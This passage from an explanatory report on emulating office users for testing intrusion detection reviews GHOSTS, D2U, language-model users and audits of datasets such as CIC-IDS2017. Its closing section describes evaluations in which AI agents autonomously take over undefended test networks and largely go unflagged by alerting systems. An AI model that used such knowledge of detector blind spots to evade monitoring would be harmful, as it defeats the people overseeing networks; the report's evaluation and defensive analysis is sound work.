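| 11:00 | Terminal | List the files in a shared folder | 5–15 minutes |

At 8:30 the email handler opens the mail program, fills in a message from sample text in the client's settings, and sends it. The desktop's logs record that the mail program started, and the mail server records the message. The client then waits a random time, say six minutes, and sends another. At 8:50 the browser handler takes over and opens pages from its list until 9:45. The word processor then saves a document to the shared drive, and the file server records this activity too.

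The user does nothing from 10:45 to 11:00. In GHOSTS, such a wait can end at a set time or when the user has instructions to respond to something that happens on the network. At 11:00 the terminal handler opens a command window and lists the files.

The staff running an exercise can interrupt this by sending the machine a new instruction, for example to download a malicious program at 10:20 with PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. Updyke and colleagues started events in their exercises this way, and to participants the commands looked as if someone at the desk had typed them. The resulting attack comes from the same machine and account as the harmless work. In the 1999 data, by contrast, most attacks came from a dedicated machine, and packet headers often revealed it.

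An experimenter can assign one timeline to a whole group of machines. If 50 machines ran this timeline with no random delays, they would all send an email at 8:30 and open a browser at 8:50. GHOSTS version 8 lets experimenters add random delays before or after an action, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *What's New in GHOSTS v8*. A random delay of up to ten minutes would spread out the first 50 emails to an average of one every 12 seconds.

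The order of the tasks would still be the same every day. An anomaly detector trained on this group could learn that nobody opens a terminal before 11:00. It would then catch an intruder who opened one at 9:00, without ever raising a false alarm on the synthetic users. In a real office, an administrator or programmer would sometimes open a terminal at 9:00. Experimenters can avoid this artifact by writing more varied timelines, but they have to think of each variation themselves.

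### Biographies and beliefs

GHOSTS can also give each simulated person a detailed biography. The Software Engineering Institute's *GHOSTS ANIMATOR Overview* describes a generator that creates more than 100 details per person, including career, finances, family and mental health. The generator draws some details purely at random and weights others to match real datasets. It can also place people in an organization, link them to each other, and change their preferences, beliefs and relationships during an exercise.

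The generator was a separate program until it became part of the main server in version 8. Version 9 adds beliefs that change with a simulated person's experiences, and charts for tracking those beliefs. SEI's overview doesn't explain how a changed belief affects the person's next action.

The link between a simulated user's biography and actions matters when testing an intrusion detection system (IDS). A simulated accountant with heavy debts and three children leaves the same host logs as any other user with the same timeline. The biography helps if an intruder reads the personnel files, or if software uses it to choose different actions.

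### What the 2018 exercises measured

Updyke and colleagues used GHOSTS in three two-week exercises between December 2017 and April 2018. They report 100 synthetic users, 34,579 hours of simulated activity and 1,652,958 timeline operations. That is about 48 operations per user per hour, or one every 75 seconds.

The clients also contacted the server 3,726,842 times to ask for new instructions or report results, which is more than two contacts for every timeline operation. On average, each client made contact about every 33 seconds. Malware often behaves similarly, checking in with a remote server for commands and sending back what it has found. The version 9 overview calls the GHOSTS server a "command-and-control server", the usual term for an attacker's server.

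If these messages cross the network under test, they could set off false alarms. An anomaly detector could also learn to accept regular check-ins as normal, which would help a real intruder hide. Updyke and colleagues write that participants must not see control traffic. Version 8 began to replace the repeated check-ins with permanent connections, though the old method remained available. Permanent connections would remove the regular timing, but every desktop would still have a long-lived connection to the same server.

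The synthetic users were too active at first. Updyke and colleagues write that they reduced the frequency of actions after the first week, following feedback from observers and participants. They also say they changed no client settings during the exercise, so it isn't clear how they did it. Such an adjustment does no harm in training, but in a test of an IDS it would change the background traffic halfway through.

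Participants rated the exercises as highly realistic, but only 22 of 62 returned the survey. They rated the whole exercise, including the storyline and the attacks, and Updyke and colleagues had no comparison exercise without GHOSTS. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how closely the synthetic users resembled office workers.

Other groups have also used GHOSTS to test detection. *Simulate user activity with the GHOSTS framework* (Nikolov, 2020) introduces it as a way to create activity for testing detection algorithms and for student exercises. A later setup, described in cylab.be's *GHOSTS v8.0 Implementation*, combines GHOSTS with Python scripts to produce background activity during simulated attacks. *Generating realistic background traffic* (Defer, 2023), a master's thesis on the same use, identifies simulating the internet and modeling human behavior as the two main difficulties.

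### Learning one person's working day

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, worked on the second difficulty by learning from recorded behavior. *D2U* (Data Driven User Emulation) (Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learns how a person moves between applications and then generates new working days in the same style.

The team installed a program on two authors' work computers that recorded every half second which application was in front. The published analysis uses 42 days from one of them, a researcher with a Mac. Eight hours of recording give 57,600 observations, which the team reduced to one every five seconds. They grouped rarely used applications into one category and filled gaps with copies of nearby activity. They kept the periods when the computer was asleep or logged out so that a simulated user would take breaks.

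The simplest model they tried was a Markov chain, in which the next application depends only on the current one. Suppose that someone in the mail program is still there five seconds later with a probability of 90%. This number is invented, as is the rest of the example. The average visit then lasts 50 seconds, which might be about right. But the probability of staying for at least ten minutes, or 120 observations, is

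0.9^119 ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 in a million. People do spend ten minutes on an email. A model that decides every five seconds whether to stay will therefore produce too many short visits and almost no long ones. Oesch and colleagues saw this in their results, with simulated users switching applications far too often.

They fixed it by separating the choice of application from the length of the visit. If a, b and c are applications, the recording a, b, b, b, a, c, c becomes

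(a, 1), (b, 3), (a, 1), (c, 2)

where each number counts five-second intervals. The model first chooses a different application from the current one, and then draws a length from the recorded visits to it. Boothe-Rabek had dealt with a similar problem in WinNTGen by fitting a formula with a long tail to people's pauses. D2U uses the recorded frequencies directly. This avoids the errors that a badly fitted formula can introduce, but the model can't produce a length that it never observed.

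The other problem was that a model trained on whole days, without regard to the time of day, produced long absences around midday and activity early and late, neither of which appeared in the recordings. The team therefore divided the recordings into hours and grouped hours with a similar mix of applications, which gave seven groups for this user. As an invented example, one group might be hours spent mostly writing, with short visits to the browser.

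To generate a day, D2U picks a group for each hour based on the time and the groups of the previous two hours. It then uses that group's model to choose applications and visit lengths. An hour in the writing group might begin with 140 seconds in a text editor, then 25 seconds in the browser, then another 300 seconds in the editor.

Forty-two days is not much data for estimating how each hour depends on the previous two. The published examples run from 7 a.m. to midnight, or 17 hours. If all 42 days covered those hours, 42 × 15 = 630 hours would have two earlier hours on the same day. Seven groups can form 49 ordered pairs, so each pair would have about 13 examples on average. If the model also treated each hour of the day separately, each combination would have less than one example on average.

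### Which model worked best

Oesch and colleagues tried three types of model. The first was the Markov chain, which chooses the next application based on the last one or two. The second was a hidden Markov model, which moves between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the visible applications. A state might correspond to a task such as preparing a presentation, but the states are unlabeled. The third was a random surfer, based on the PageRank method for ranking web pages. It sometimes chooses the next application based on the current one and sometimes independently of it.

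Six settings of these models and four ways of representing the day gave the team 24 combinations. All three model types did best with separate visit lengths and hourly groups. Under those conditions, the team preferred the Markov chain that looked back two steps and the hidden Markov models with five or seven states. The random surfer switched too rapidly and logged out too often in the middle of the day. This may be partly because its settings biased it strongly toward jumping about half the time.

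They reached these conclusions by comparing colored charts of real and generated days by eye. They explain that nobody knows which combination of measures captures realistic behavior, and call the work preliminary. The charts can show large errors, such as constant switching, but can't reliably distinguish models that look similar. They also compared the generated days with the same person's recordings that had trained the models, so the comparison can't show how well the method works for anyone else.

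### From a generated day to real applications

D2U writes each generated day to a configuration file and sends the file to a virtual or physical machine. Software on that machine runs a Python plug-in for each type of action, such as browsing, editing a document, sending email or logging in to another computer. Experimenters can also interrupt a simulated user with a new action or add one to the user's queue. In 2021, Oesch and colleagues reported more than 300 active synthetic users in a network for testing defensive products.

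The model mostly learns only which application a user chooses. It might assign a simulated user 140 seconds in the browser, but the software picks websites from a list of the 100 most popular in the United States. The probability of opening or closing a tab comes from the recorded user. If the real user spends those 140 seconds on an internal purchasing system, the simulated user visits a popular public site instead. This difference affects the server logs more than the desktop's list of started programs.

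Oesch and colleagues tested the software with models of two of the paper's authors. If all 300 synthetic users came from those two models, the network would have had 300 different schedules but only two sets of habits, and generating more days of activity would not have added any. The team planned to record administrators, managers and other staff.

The D2U paper describes its system as the first known emulator to build user models from sequences of application use. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's software listing makes the broader claim that no existing user emulator used models based on data science and real user data. The narrower claim is more plausible, because WinNTGen had already used recorded browsing habits in 2003, though only for actions within an application.

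A simpler alternative is to replay recorded behavior. Oesch and colleagues cite software by Dutta and colleagues that replayed the recorded behavior of West Point cadets on live machines to test detectors of malicious insiders. Replay preserves links between actions that a model may lose, such as a person returning to a document after a meeting. But a recording covers a limited number of days, and a detector trained on those days would recognize them in the test.

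The D2U recordings and sample configuration files are public, so others can study the data and use it with different software. The team kept its modeling code private, and Oak Ridge lists the emulator as closed source. A US patent on the method followed in 2025 (Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, *Data driven computer user emulation*).

### Users who learn from failure

D2U's probabilities don't change during a run, so a simulated user may keep trying to send an attachment that is too large for the mail server. A person would find another way, possibly breaking a security rule.

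Cognitive models try to reproduce this sort of learning. Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2018), in *Simulations in Cyber-Security*, explain the difference from a Markov chain. A Markov user in a given situation has a fixed probability for each next action. A cognitive user assigns each action a utility, a number for how useful it expects the action to be, and updates that number after trying it. A common rule is

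new utility = old utility + learning rate × (reward − old utility)

Suppose a simulated worker needs to share a large file. Emailing it has a utility of 10, the shared drive has 8, and the learning rate is 0.2. The mail server rejects the file, so the reward is 0:

new utility of email = 10 + 0.2 × (0 − 10) = 8

After a second failure, the utility of email falls to 6.4, and the worker switches to the shared drive. Real models usually add some randomness, so the worker might switch earlier or try email again later.

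Psychologists and computer scientists have built general software for building cognitive models. Two well-known examples are ACT-R, suited to predicting how long a person takes to remember a fact, and Soar, suited to planning over several steps. Researchers have used cognitive models to predict parts of computer use, such as which links people follow on a website. Veksler and colleagues suggest that a fuller model could predict when strict password rules lead staff to save passwords in a text file. An intruder could then exploit the simulated mistake by finding that file.

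However, they describe cognitive users of an emulated network mostly as a future possibility. Their working example is a simpler synthetic user in CyberVAN, a testbed that connects virtual machines running real operating systems through a simulated network. This "console user", from the company Skaion, waits for a random time and then uses a Markov chain to choose its next activity. It uses a real browser, checks mail and posts in a web forum.

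Veksler and colleagues write that a cognitive model would be far more informative than this, but they don't report comparing the two in the testbed. Oesch and colleagues mention DASH, a project from the DETER testbed that went further toward cognitive modeling. Its simulated people pursue goals, have wrong or incomplete ideas about security, and make less rational decisions under stress.

To build a cognitive model, someone must also specify what each user knows and wants, and which actions are available. This is manageable for a study of passwords, but simulating a whole office requires describing the goals and knowledge of accountants, engineers and secretaries in enough detail for software to act on them.

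### Asking a language model

A language model contains much general knowledge about office work, so the experimenter has less to specify. The Software Engineering Institute's *Setting Up Shadows*, a guide updated in October 2024, explains how to connect one to GHOSTS. GHOSTS clients can query the Shadows service for an NPC's next action, and Shadows sends the query to a language model on local hardware and returns the answer. Shadows can also generate chat messages, social media posts, and content for spreadsheets and web pages, with a separately configured model for each.

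Other software has to turn the model's answer into actions. If the model replies that an accountant should review the quarterly budget, that software has to find the right file, open it in the spreadsheet program and decide what to type. A handler can do the mechanical steps, such as opening the file and typing. Someone also has to decide how much of the accountant's history to include in each question. With too little, the model might have the accountant start the same budget every morning.

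By version 9, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) had replaced Shadows with RangerAI. SEI describes GHOSTS users as able to reason, chat and create content with language models. That description lists features, and the Shadows guide gives installation instructions, so neither is evidence that a language model chooses a more realistic sequence of actions than a timeline or D2U.

The clearest advantage of language models is in the text they produce. Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 emails had realistic word pairs but made no sense, and GHOSTS timelines draw on prepared samples. A language model can answer the message that a simulated user received. This matters when an intruder reads the mail on a captured machine or sends a phishing email and waits for a reply, but it matters much less for a detector that examines only packet headers.

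A language model may also respond to events that no timeline covers. If the file server is down, the simulated user could tell a colleague and work on something else. But if every user in the office uses the same model with similar instructions, they may all respond alike. Their emails may also have the same phrases and length, which would be a new simulation artifact.

### Repeatability, cost and invented behavior

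To compare two detectors fairly, a tester should give both the same background activity. The tester can do this in GHOSTS by using the same timeline and random delays, and in D2U by reusing the configuration files. A language model may produce different output from the same prompt, and its output may also change after an update. The tester can save the model's output and replay it in the next run, but the simulated users then won't respond to what happens in that run.

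Attacks can make runs harder to compare when simulated users respond to what happens on the network. If an attack shuts down the mail server in one run but not in the next, users who follow a fixed list of actions will keep trying to send mail. Users who respond to the outage will do something else, so their background activity will differ between the runs even if the tester started both identically. This difference is realistic, but the tester then needs several runs to distinguish the detector's effect from chance.

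Training and test data should not contain the same activity, since a detector could then memorize it. D2U suits this well because the tester can generate new days for the test from the same model, save them, and give every detector the same saved days. Timelines can also work, but the tester has to write enough variation into them.

The computing power a language model needs depends on how often the software calls it. At the rate of the 2018 GHOSTS exercises, 100 users would need nearly 4,800 decisions an hour. If a model took three seconds per decision, one copy could make 1,200 an hour, so the network would need four copies running constantly. If the model only chose a new task every 15 minutes and handlers did the rest, 100 users would need 400 decisions an hour, and one copy would be enough. If the model runs locally, as in Shadows, the test network doesn't need an internet connection.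 Choosing the next action from a timeline or a D2U configuration file takes almost no computing power, although both methods need machines to run the applications.

Language models can also invent people and files, so a simulated accountant might email a colleague who doesn't exist or look for a folder that nobody created. The mail server would return the message, and the file server would record a failed request. An intruder exploring an unfamiliar network leaves similar records. Real employees make these mistakes too, but if synthetic users make many more of them, a detector will raise too many false alarms, or the tester will have to make it less sensitive. Either way, the intruder would seem harder to detect than in a real office.

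Experimenters can reduce this problem by letting the model choose only from lists of existing people, files and applications. The restriction also removes some of the variety that was the reason for using a language model. It doesn't prevent strange sequences of valid actions, such as a simulated secretary opening the same presentation 40 times.

### Writing the workflow once

NetGent, a research system from 2025, uses a language model to write a workflow as code, then runs that code without calling the model for every click. It was designed to produce web application traffic for training machine learning systems, not to simulate a whole office.

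With NetGent, the experimenter describes in ordinary language what to do in each situation. For a video site, the instructions might be to dismiss a cookie notice if one appears, log in if a login page appears, and press play when the video page is open. NetGent turns the description into states and possible moves between them, and a language model writes code to recognize each state and act on it. Later runs reuse the code. If a change to the site's layout breaks the code, the model can write a replacement for that step.

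If a site doesn't change, the tester might pay for the model's work once for 1,000 visits instead of 1,000 times. Running the code is also more repeatable than using the model to make new decisions each time. NetGent operates a real browser, so the browser produces the packets and the machine it runs on can record that it started.

The disadvantage is that 1,000 runs of the same code may follow the same path through the site. Experimenters can vary the video, the pauses or the order of the steps, but something else has to choose those variations. NetGent mainly provides a way to carry out a task, and does not determine which task a particular person would do next.

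It could therefore complement the other systems. A model like D2U's could decide that a user spends the next ten minutes in the browser, and prewritten code could operate the website during that time. A language model could write the user's emails before the run, so the experimenter could check them for invented names. This combination would need few resources to run and be easy to repeat, but its users would still handle only situations someone had prepared for.

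### Packets without a person

Learned packet generators produce traffic without simulating a person's actions, such as opening a browser or saving a document. NetSSM (2025) and CascadeNet (2026) learn from recorded network traffic which packets tend to follow each other, including effects of human behavior that are visible in the recordings. They then generate new traces, which are records of packets in order.

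This can be a good way to produce a lot of varied traffic for a detector that reads only packets, and it needs no desktops, licenses or handlers. Mahoney and Chan found that the main weakness of the 1999 data was too little variety in packet headers. Generated headers could vary more than those from a few identical virtual machines if the training traffic came from thousands of different machines. But the generated packets leave no record of office work in host logs.

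Synthetic users and packet generators also differ in what they leave in server logs. Veksler and colleagues give the example of someone looking up a document on a website. The web server contacts an authentication server to check the login, a database to find the document and a file server to fetch it. A synthetic user with a real browser triggers all of these requests, and each server can record its part. A packet generator might reproduce the traffic between the machines if its training data included it, but the servers' logs would be empty.

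GHOSTS has an intermediate option, a Lite client that creates network traffic without starting real applications. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) recommends it for running hundreds of users on one computer. Real servers can answer and log its requests, but the client's machine has no record of a browser or word processor running. The SEI recommends the full Windows client when participants can observe the desktop. An intruder who gets onto a machine running the Lite client may also notice that it sends web requests without a browser open.

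## How can anyone tell whether simulated activity is realistic enough?

Simulated activity always differs from real activity in some way, but it is realistic enough for a particular test if the differences wouldn't change the result. Lincoln Laboratory matched its 1999 traffic to a real base in volume, time of day and word frequency, but one byte of the source address was still enough to detect 45% of the attacks. The same traffic might have been adequate for testing whether a firewall could keep up with a small base's traffic.

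*NetReplica* (Daneshamooz, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) judged generated traffic by how well it trained models to predict transmission times for streamed video. On slow connections, models trained on the generated traffic had errors up to 47% smaller than models trained only on recordings from a production network. This is good evidence for using the generator in streaming research, but little evidence about whether it suits IDS testing.

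To check whether simulated activity is realistic enough for testing an intrusion detection system (IDS), testers can compare its statistics with those of a real network, compare a detector's false alarms on both, look for single features that reveal which activity is an attack, or ask experts to tell simulated activity from real activity.

### Comparing statistics

Testers compare the simulated network with a real one by measuring the same features on both, such as traffic volume, session lengths or the number of different browsers. This can reveal what the simulation lacks. Mahoney and Chan, for example, found far fewer client addresses in the simulation than at a real server. The comparison misses differences in features that nobody measured, and the result depends on which real network the testers choose.

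Features can also match individually but not in combination. Suppose that 20% of logins in a real office happen at night, 20% are by administrators, and these are the same logins. A simulation that chooses the time and the person independently gets both percentages right. But only 4% of its logins are by administrators at night, and 16% are by ordinary staff at night, which never happens in the real office. A detector that raises an alarm when ordinary staff log in at night would raise no false alarms in the real office and many in the simulation.

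### Comparing false alarms

Testers can run a detector with the same settings on the emulated and real networks and compare its false alarm rates directly. McHugh found no such comparison in Lincoln's published record. The results apply only to that detector, and unnoticed attacks on the real network can distort them.

Testers should compare false alarms by cause, because equal totals can have different causes. For example, a detector might raise 40 false alarms on short, harmless scans in the real network and 40 on misspelled commands in the simulated one. Setting the detector to ignore short scans would then remove the false alarms in the real network but not those in the simulation.

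They also need enough alarms. Counts of 10 and 16 false alarms differ by 6, but if false alarms occur independently, the standard deviation of that difference is about √(10 + 16) ≈ 5, so it could easily be chance.

### Looking for one telling feature

In *Castles Built on Sand* (2023), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues applied a very simple version of this test to 17 security datasets, 14 of them of network traffic. For each feature, they found the cutoff that best separated attacks from harmless activity. They scored each cutoff by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In USB-IDS-1, a dataset of denial-of-service attacks, a cutoff on a single feature scored 0.999.

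A high score doesn't prove that the feature is a simulation artifact. A flooding attack sends many packets, so a rule that counts packets may be valid. Someone has to explain how the feature relates to the attack, and testing it on another dataset can help. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for a flooding tool called Hulk in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*. A classifier that used only the window size at the start of a connection identified Hulk almost perfectly in a 2018 dataset, but one using the same feature in a 2017 dataset identified no Hulk connections. The window size evidently reflected how each laboratory had set up its machines.

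A low score doesn't show that a dataset is realistic either. Suppose that both the attacker and the harmless users send half their packets with a time-to-live (TTL) of 63 and half with 127, and use two window sizes equally often. If the attacker always pairs 63 with the small window and 127 with the large one, while the harmless users do the opposite, neither feature alone helps distinguish the attacker from the users, but both together do so perfectly.

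The result also depends on which features the testers include. D'hooge and colleagues removed features they considered unfair shortcuts from CTU-13, a dataset of traffic from hijacked computers. With the nine features that remained, they found no rule better than guessing. Flood and colleagues started from 15 features, used a different selection of harmless traffic and allowed more than one cutoff. In four of the dataset's 13 attack scenarios, they found a feature that separated the main attack perfectly.

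### Asking experts

An evaluator can show experts recordings in random order, half of them simulated, and ask which are which. An expert who guesses on 20 recordings has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so a score of 15 would be fairly strong evidence of a visible difference. A lower score would be weak evidence that there is no difference, because an expert who correctly identifies 70% of recordings on average would still score below 15 about 58% of the time.

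Experts also notice different things than detectors do. A person watching a desktop may spot nonsense in an email that a packet-reading detector never examines, but will miss a telltale value in a packet header. The test is therefore most useful for training exercises, where the simulation has to convince people. The survey after the 2018 GHOSTS exercises wasn't such a test, because participants didn't have to tell real users from simulated ones.

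### KDD Cup 1999 and NSL-KDD

Many researchers kept using Lincoln's data after 2003, often without handling the packets themselves. According to Brugger, the organizers of the KDD Cup 1999 made their dataset from the 1998 evaluation's packet recordings. Flood and colleagues trace it to the 1999 evaluation, apparently by mistake. Participants received a table of connections, which suited data mining researchers who knew little about networks.

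In 2007, Brugger urged researchers to stop using the dataset and asked the two websites that distributed it to post a warning. His objection rests partly on an analogy, because Mahoney and Chan found the TTL artifact he cites in the 1999 data and hadn't looked for it in the 1998 data behind the contest. But McHugh's criticism that nobody had validated the traffic applies directly to the 1998 data.

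Tavallaee and colleagues published a revised version, NSL-KDD, in 2009. It fixed some problems in the table, but it reused the same connections, so it still lacked the visitors and harmless junk traffic missing from the original simulation. D'hooge and colleagues call it the most studied dataset in network intrusion detection, and report that researchers have since found more features in it that reveal which connections are attacks.

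D'hooge and colleagues also partly defend how Lincoln chose the attacks. The original designers put attacks in the test data that were absent from the training data, so a detector couldn't succeed just by memorizing. D'hooge and colleagues overstate this when they describe the two sets of attacks as not overlapping at all, since the 1998 test also repeated old attack types. But their results support the general point. After they removed the known giveaways, the five best single features in NSL-KDD scored between 0.745 and 0.819, well below those in several newer datasets. This defense doesn't make the false alarm rates any more believable.

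### A much larger dataset from 2009

DARPA's 2009 dataset simulates traffic between a large network and the internet over ten days in November. Gharaibeh and Papadopoulos described it about five years later in *DARPA-2009 Intrusion Detection Dataset Report*. They had no information about how its creators had generated the traffic, so they worked out the network's layout from the packets.

The dataset resolves McHugh's complaint about volume. About 620 gigabytes a day crossed the network's edge over ten days, compared with 411 megabytes a day in 1999. Almost 18,000 outside addresses completed a connection, but that count includes web servers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 29 clients of 1999.

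The harmless traffic consists mainly of web browsing, email and name lookups, and its volume follows a similar pattern every day. Simulated machines sent about 3.25 billion packets to the standard port for unencrypted web traffic but only 12,274 to the port for encrypted traffic. The second figure looks far too low for 2009, when banks and webmail services already used encryption. An anomaly detector trained on this data might flag an ordinary visit to a bank's website.

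Gharaibeh and Papadopoulos compare the two datasets only briefly, noting that the 1999 data has attack-free days for training, while every day in the 2009 data has attacks. They repeat the criticisms of the 1999 data but say they didn't check the 2009 data for similar faults. They still expected it to remain useful, especially for anomaly detectors, for which the missing check matters most.

### CIC-IDS2017 and its labels

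The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CIC-IDS2017 to overcome the weaknesses of older datasets. Software agents trained on network events caused by real people generated its harmless traffic by browsing the web, transferring files, sending mail and logging in to other machines. The dataset summarizes over 2.8 million connections, each with about 80 features and a label.

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) compared these summaries with the original packets and examined the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that produced them. A TCP connection normally ends only after both sides have announced that they have finished sending, but CICFlowMeter closed its record at the first announcement and put the remaining packets in a new record with the same label. These leftover records made up 25.9% of the dataset.

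The dataset's labels were also flawed because its creators labeled every connection between an attacker and a victim during an attack's time window as part of that attack, even if the attacker sent no data. In the botnet attack, for instance, the controller rejected two-thirds of the infected machines' attempts to connect. A classifier trained on these records learned to recognize failed connections instead of botnet traffic.

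Engelen and colleagues repaired the program, rebuilt the records and moved the empty connections out of the attack classes. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 75% of the records and tested it on the rest. The F1 score in the table combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and equals 1 when both are 100%.

| Attack | Records before | Records after | F1 before | F1 after |
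|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slowhttptest (tying up a server with slow requests) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The average F1, weighted by class size, was 0.99 both before and after, because harmless connections and large floods dominate the dataset. A researcher who looked only at the average would have missed all these errors. The cross-site scripting score comes from a very small test set.

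The published audit itself contains a counting error. It lists 447,362 "attempted" attack records, which is exactly the number of harmless records that disappeared when the team repaired the program. Removing empty connections reduced the attack classes by only 9,103 records in total. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) later examined errors in both CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor.

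D'hooge and colleagues found that the dataset "remains a trivial dataset to classify" even with corrected labels. For distributed floods, the five best single features scored between 0.993 and 0.998. When they pooled the floods from three datasets and removed known shortcuts, the best scores fell to between 0.702 and 0.728. Because both changes contributed to the drop, it doesn't show how much harder pooling alone would make the test.

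### What the classifiers had learned

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) examined classifiers trained on CIC-IDS2017. Their tool, Trustee, builds a small decision tree that imitates a classifier as closely as possible, so that a person can see which features drive its decisions. They then tested their explanations by changing the data.

One classifier read 4,480 individual bits from packet headers and had an F1 of 0.999. The tree showed that it relied on the TTL, as some detectors had in 1999. All attacks came from machines outside the network, and the harmless traffic came from machines inside it. Each router lowers the TTL by one, which can change every bit of it, as when 128 (10000000 in binary) becomes 127 (01111111). The TTL also separated the distributed floods from the other attacks, because most attacks came from a Linux machine with a starting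 TTL of 64 and the floods came from Windows with a starting TTL of 128.

Jacobs and colleagues removed the TTL and other prominent features one after another, retraining the classifier each time. With only the TCP options left, it still had an F1 of 0.990. Removing one artifact therefore doesn't make a dataset safe if the classifier can use another.

Jacobs and colleagues also tested a random forest on Heartbleed, an attack that exploits a software bug to read a server's memory. The attacker sends a short message but overstates its length, and the server fills its reply with whatever is in memory. CIC-IDS2017 has only 11 records of this attack, and in all of them the attacker kept the connection open between messages. The classifier identified every example in the original test data. But when they made 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool and closed each connection after the server's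 reply, the classifier missed all of them.

### Six recurring faults

Flood and colleagues examined seven datasets, including CIC-IDS2017, and more than 65 types of attack. They grouped records with similar byte counts and the same destination port, then picked an example from each group and inspected its packets. They found six recurring faults:

- attacks repeated with almost no variation;
- features that reveal an attack but have nothing to do with how it works;
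- background services labeled as attacks for no clear reason;
- failed attacks, such as those on closed ports, that leave nearly identical records;
- variation that comes only from network problems, such as lost packets;
- wrong labels.

They measured the second fault by training a random forest on one feature at a time. CIC-IDS2017 had 12 attack types with enough records to score, and the best single feature had an F1 of at least 0.96 for nine of them. UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015, also had the TTL problem. Its TTL and protocol features alone could separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy.

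The faults can make a complicated detector look necessary when it isn't. LUCID, a neural network that detects floods, had an F1 score of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017 using 100 features. Flood and colleagues got the same score from a random forest using three. All the denial-of-service attacks targeted one default web page, so 97% of the server's replies to them were nearly the same size, and no harmless connection had a reply of that size. LUCID might still do better than the random forest on a real network, but this dataset can't show whether it would.

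For comparison, they ran four of their measures on a collection of mostly real datasets from other fields, such as medicine and satellite imaging. The measures flagged problems about three times as often in the intrusion datasets. This is weak evidence against simulation itself, because the comparison didn't include real network traffic.

Part of this search can be automated. ShortcutCatcher, a tool by Zhao and colleagues, repeatedly removes features that a classifier relies on but that wouldn't be reliable on another network. They found unnoticed shortcuts in encrypted traffic datasets, though their classifiers identify types of traffic in general, not just attacks.

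### Which faults come from the simulated users?

Better simulated users would fix only some of the problems in CIC-IDS2017:

| Problem | Where it comes from | Would better simulated users help? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless users visit large web pages, while attackers target a small one | Simulated users | Yes |
| Attacks come from outside and harmless traffic from inside | Network layout | Partly, if some harmless users were outside |
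| Heartbleed connections always stay open | Attack script | No |
| One connection becomes two records | Feature extraction | No |
| Empty connections count as attacks | Labeling | No |
| Machines resend over 15% of TCP packets, against a usual maximum of about 3% | Network conditions | No |

Flood and colleagues recommend that every dataset include normal use of the service under attack. In CIC-IDS2017, harmless users would also load the default page, so a detector would have to recognize the attack by something other than the size of the page.

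The table may make the simulated users look better than they were, because the auditors focused on attacks. Flood and colleagues inspected the records in each attack class, and Engelen and colleagues accepted that the harmless behavior was diverse. Neither team compared the simulated users with the people whose activity was used to train them.

### Have government laboratories checked against host logs?

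The datasets in these audits contain packets and connection summaries, so the results provide almost no evidence about host logs. To validate synthetic users for a detector that uses host logs, a laboratory would have to record logins, program launches and file openings from both simulated users and real staff with similar jobs and software. It could then compare the two groups' statistics, false alarms and most revealing features.

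The published evaluations of WinNTGen, GHOSTS and D2U, all from government-funded laboratories, do not go this far. Oak Ridge came closest with D2U, but its recordings of one researcher showed only which application was in the foreground, not the logins, program launches and file openings that host logs contain.

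## What can an emulated network show about an AI intruder's stealth?

A test of an AI intruder uses the same parts as a test of an intrusion detection system (IDS), but it scores the intruder instead of the detector. The detector stays fixed, and the tester measures how long the intruder avoids discovery or how many alarms it sets off. Both measurements depend on the harmless activity around the attack, so any fault in the synthetic users can affect the stealth score. The UK government has so far avoided this problem on its cyber ranges by not scoring stealth.

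### Intruders with nobody to hide from

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, built a range called "The Last Ones" with about 20 hosts on four subnetworks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

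Neither result concerns stealth. AISI wrote in April that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that models faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. In May, AISI called the networks "undefended", and in July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* listed the same three gaps. None of these posts mentions simulated users, but they leave the details of the range to a separate technical paper, so it may still have had them.

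AISI acknowledges this limit, saying it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It has planned to add defenses for some time, and *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes ranges designed to include defensive tooling. Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, also recommend active defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents hacking challenges that people had struggled with even with a chatbot's help. The agents solved each one in under an hour, with nobody trying to catch them.

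In a different exercise, AISI observed how real detectors responded to an AI intruder. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the original but no production users or real data. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials.

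The basic system's failure is probably relevant to real networks too, because more harmless activity wouldn't have helped it. The advanced system's detections are harder to interpret because AISI doesn't report how many alarms harmless activity caused, and unexpected traffic may be easier to recognize in an environment with no production users.

### AI defenders with a stopwatch

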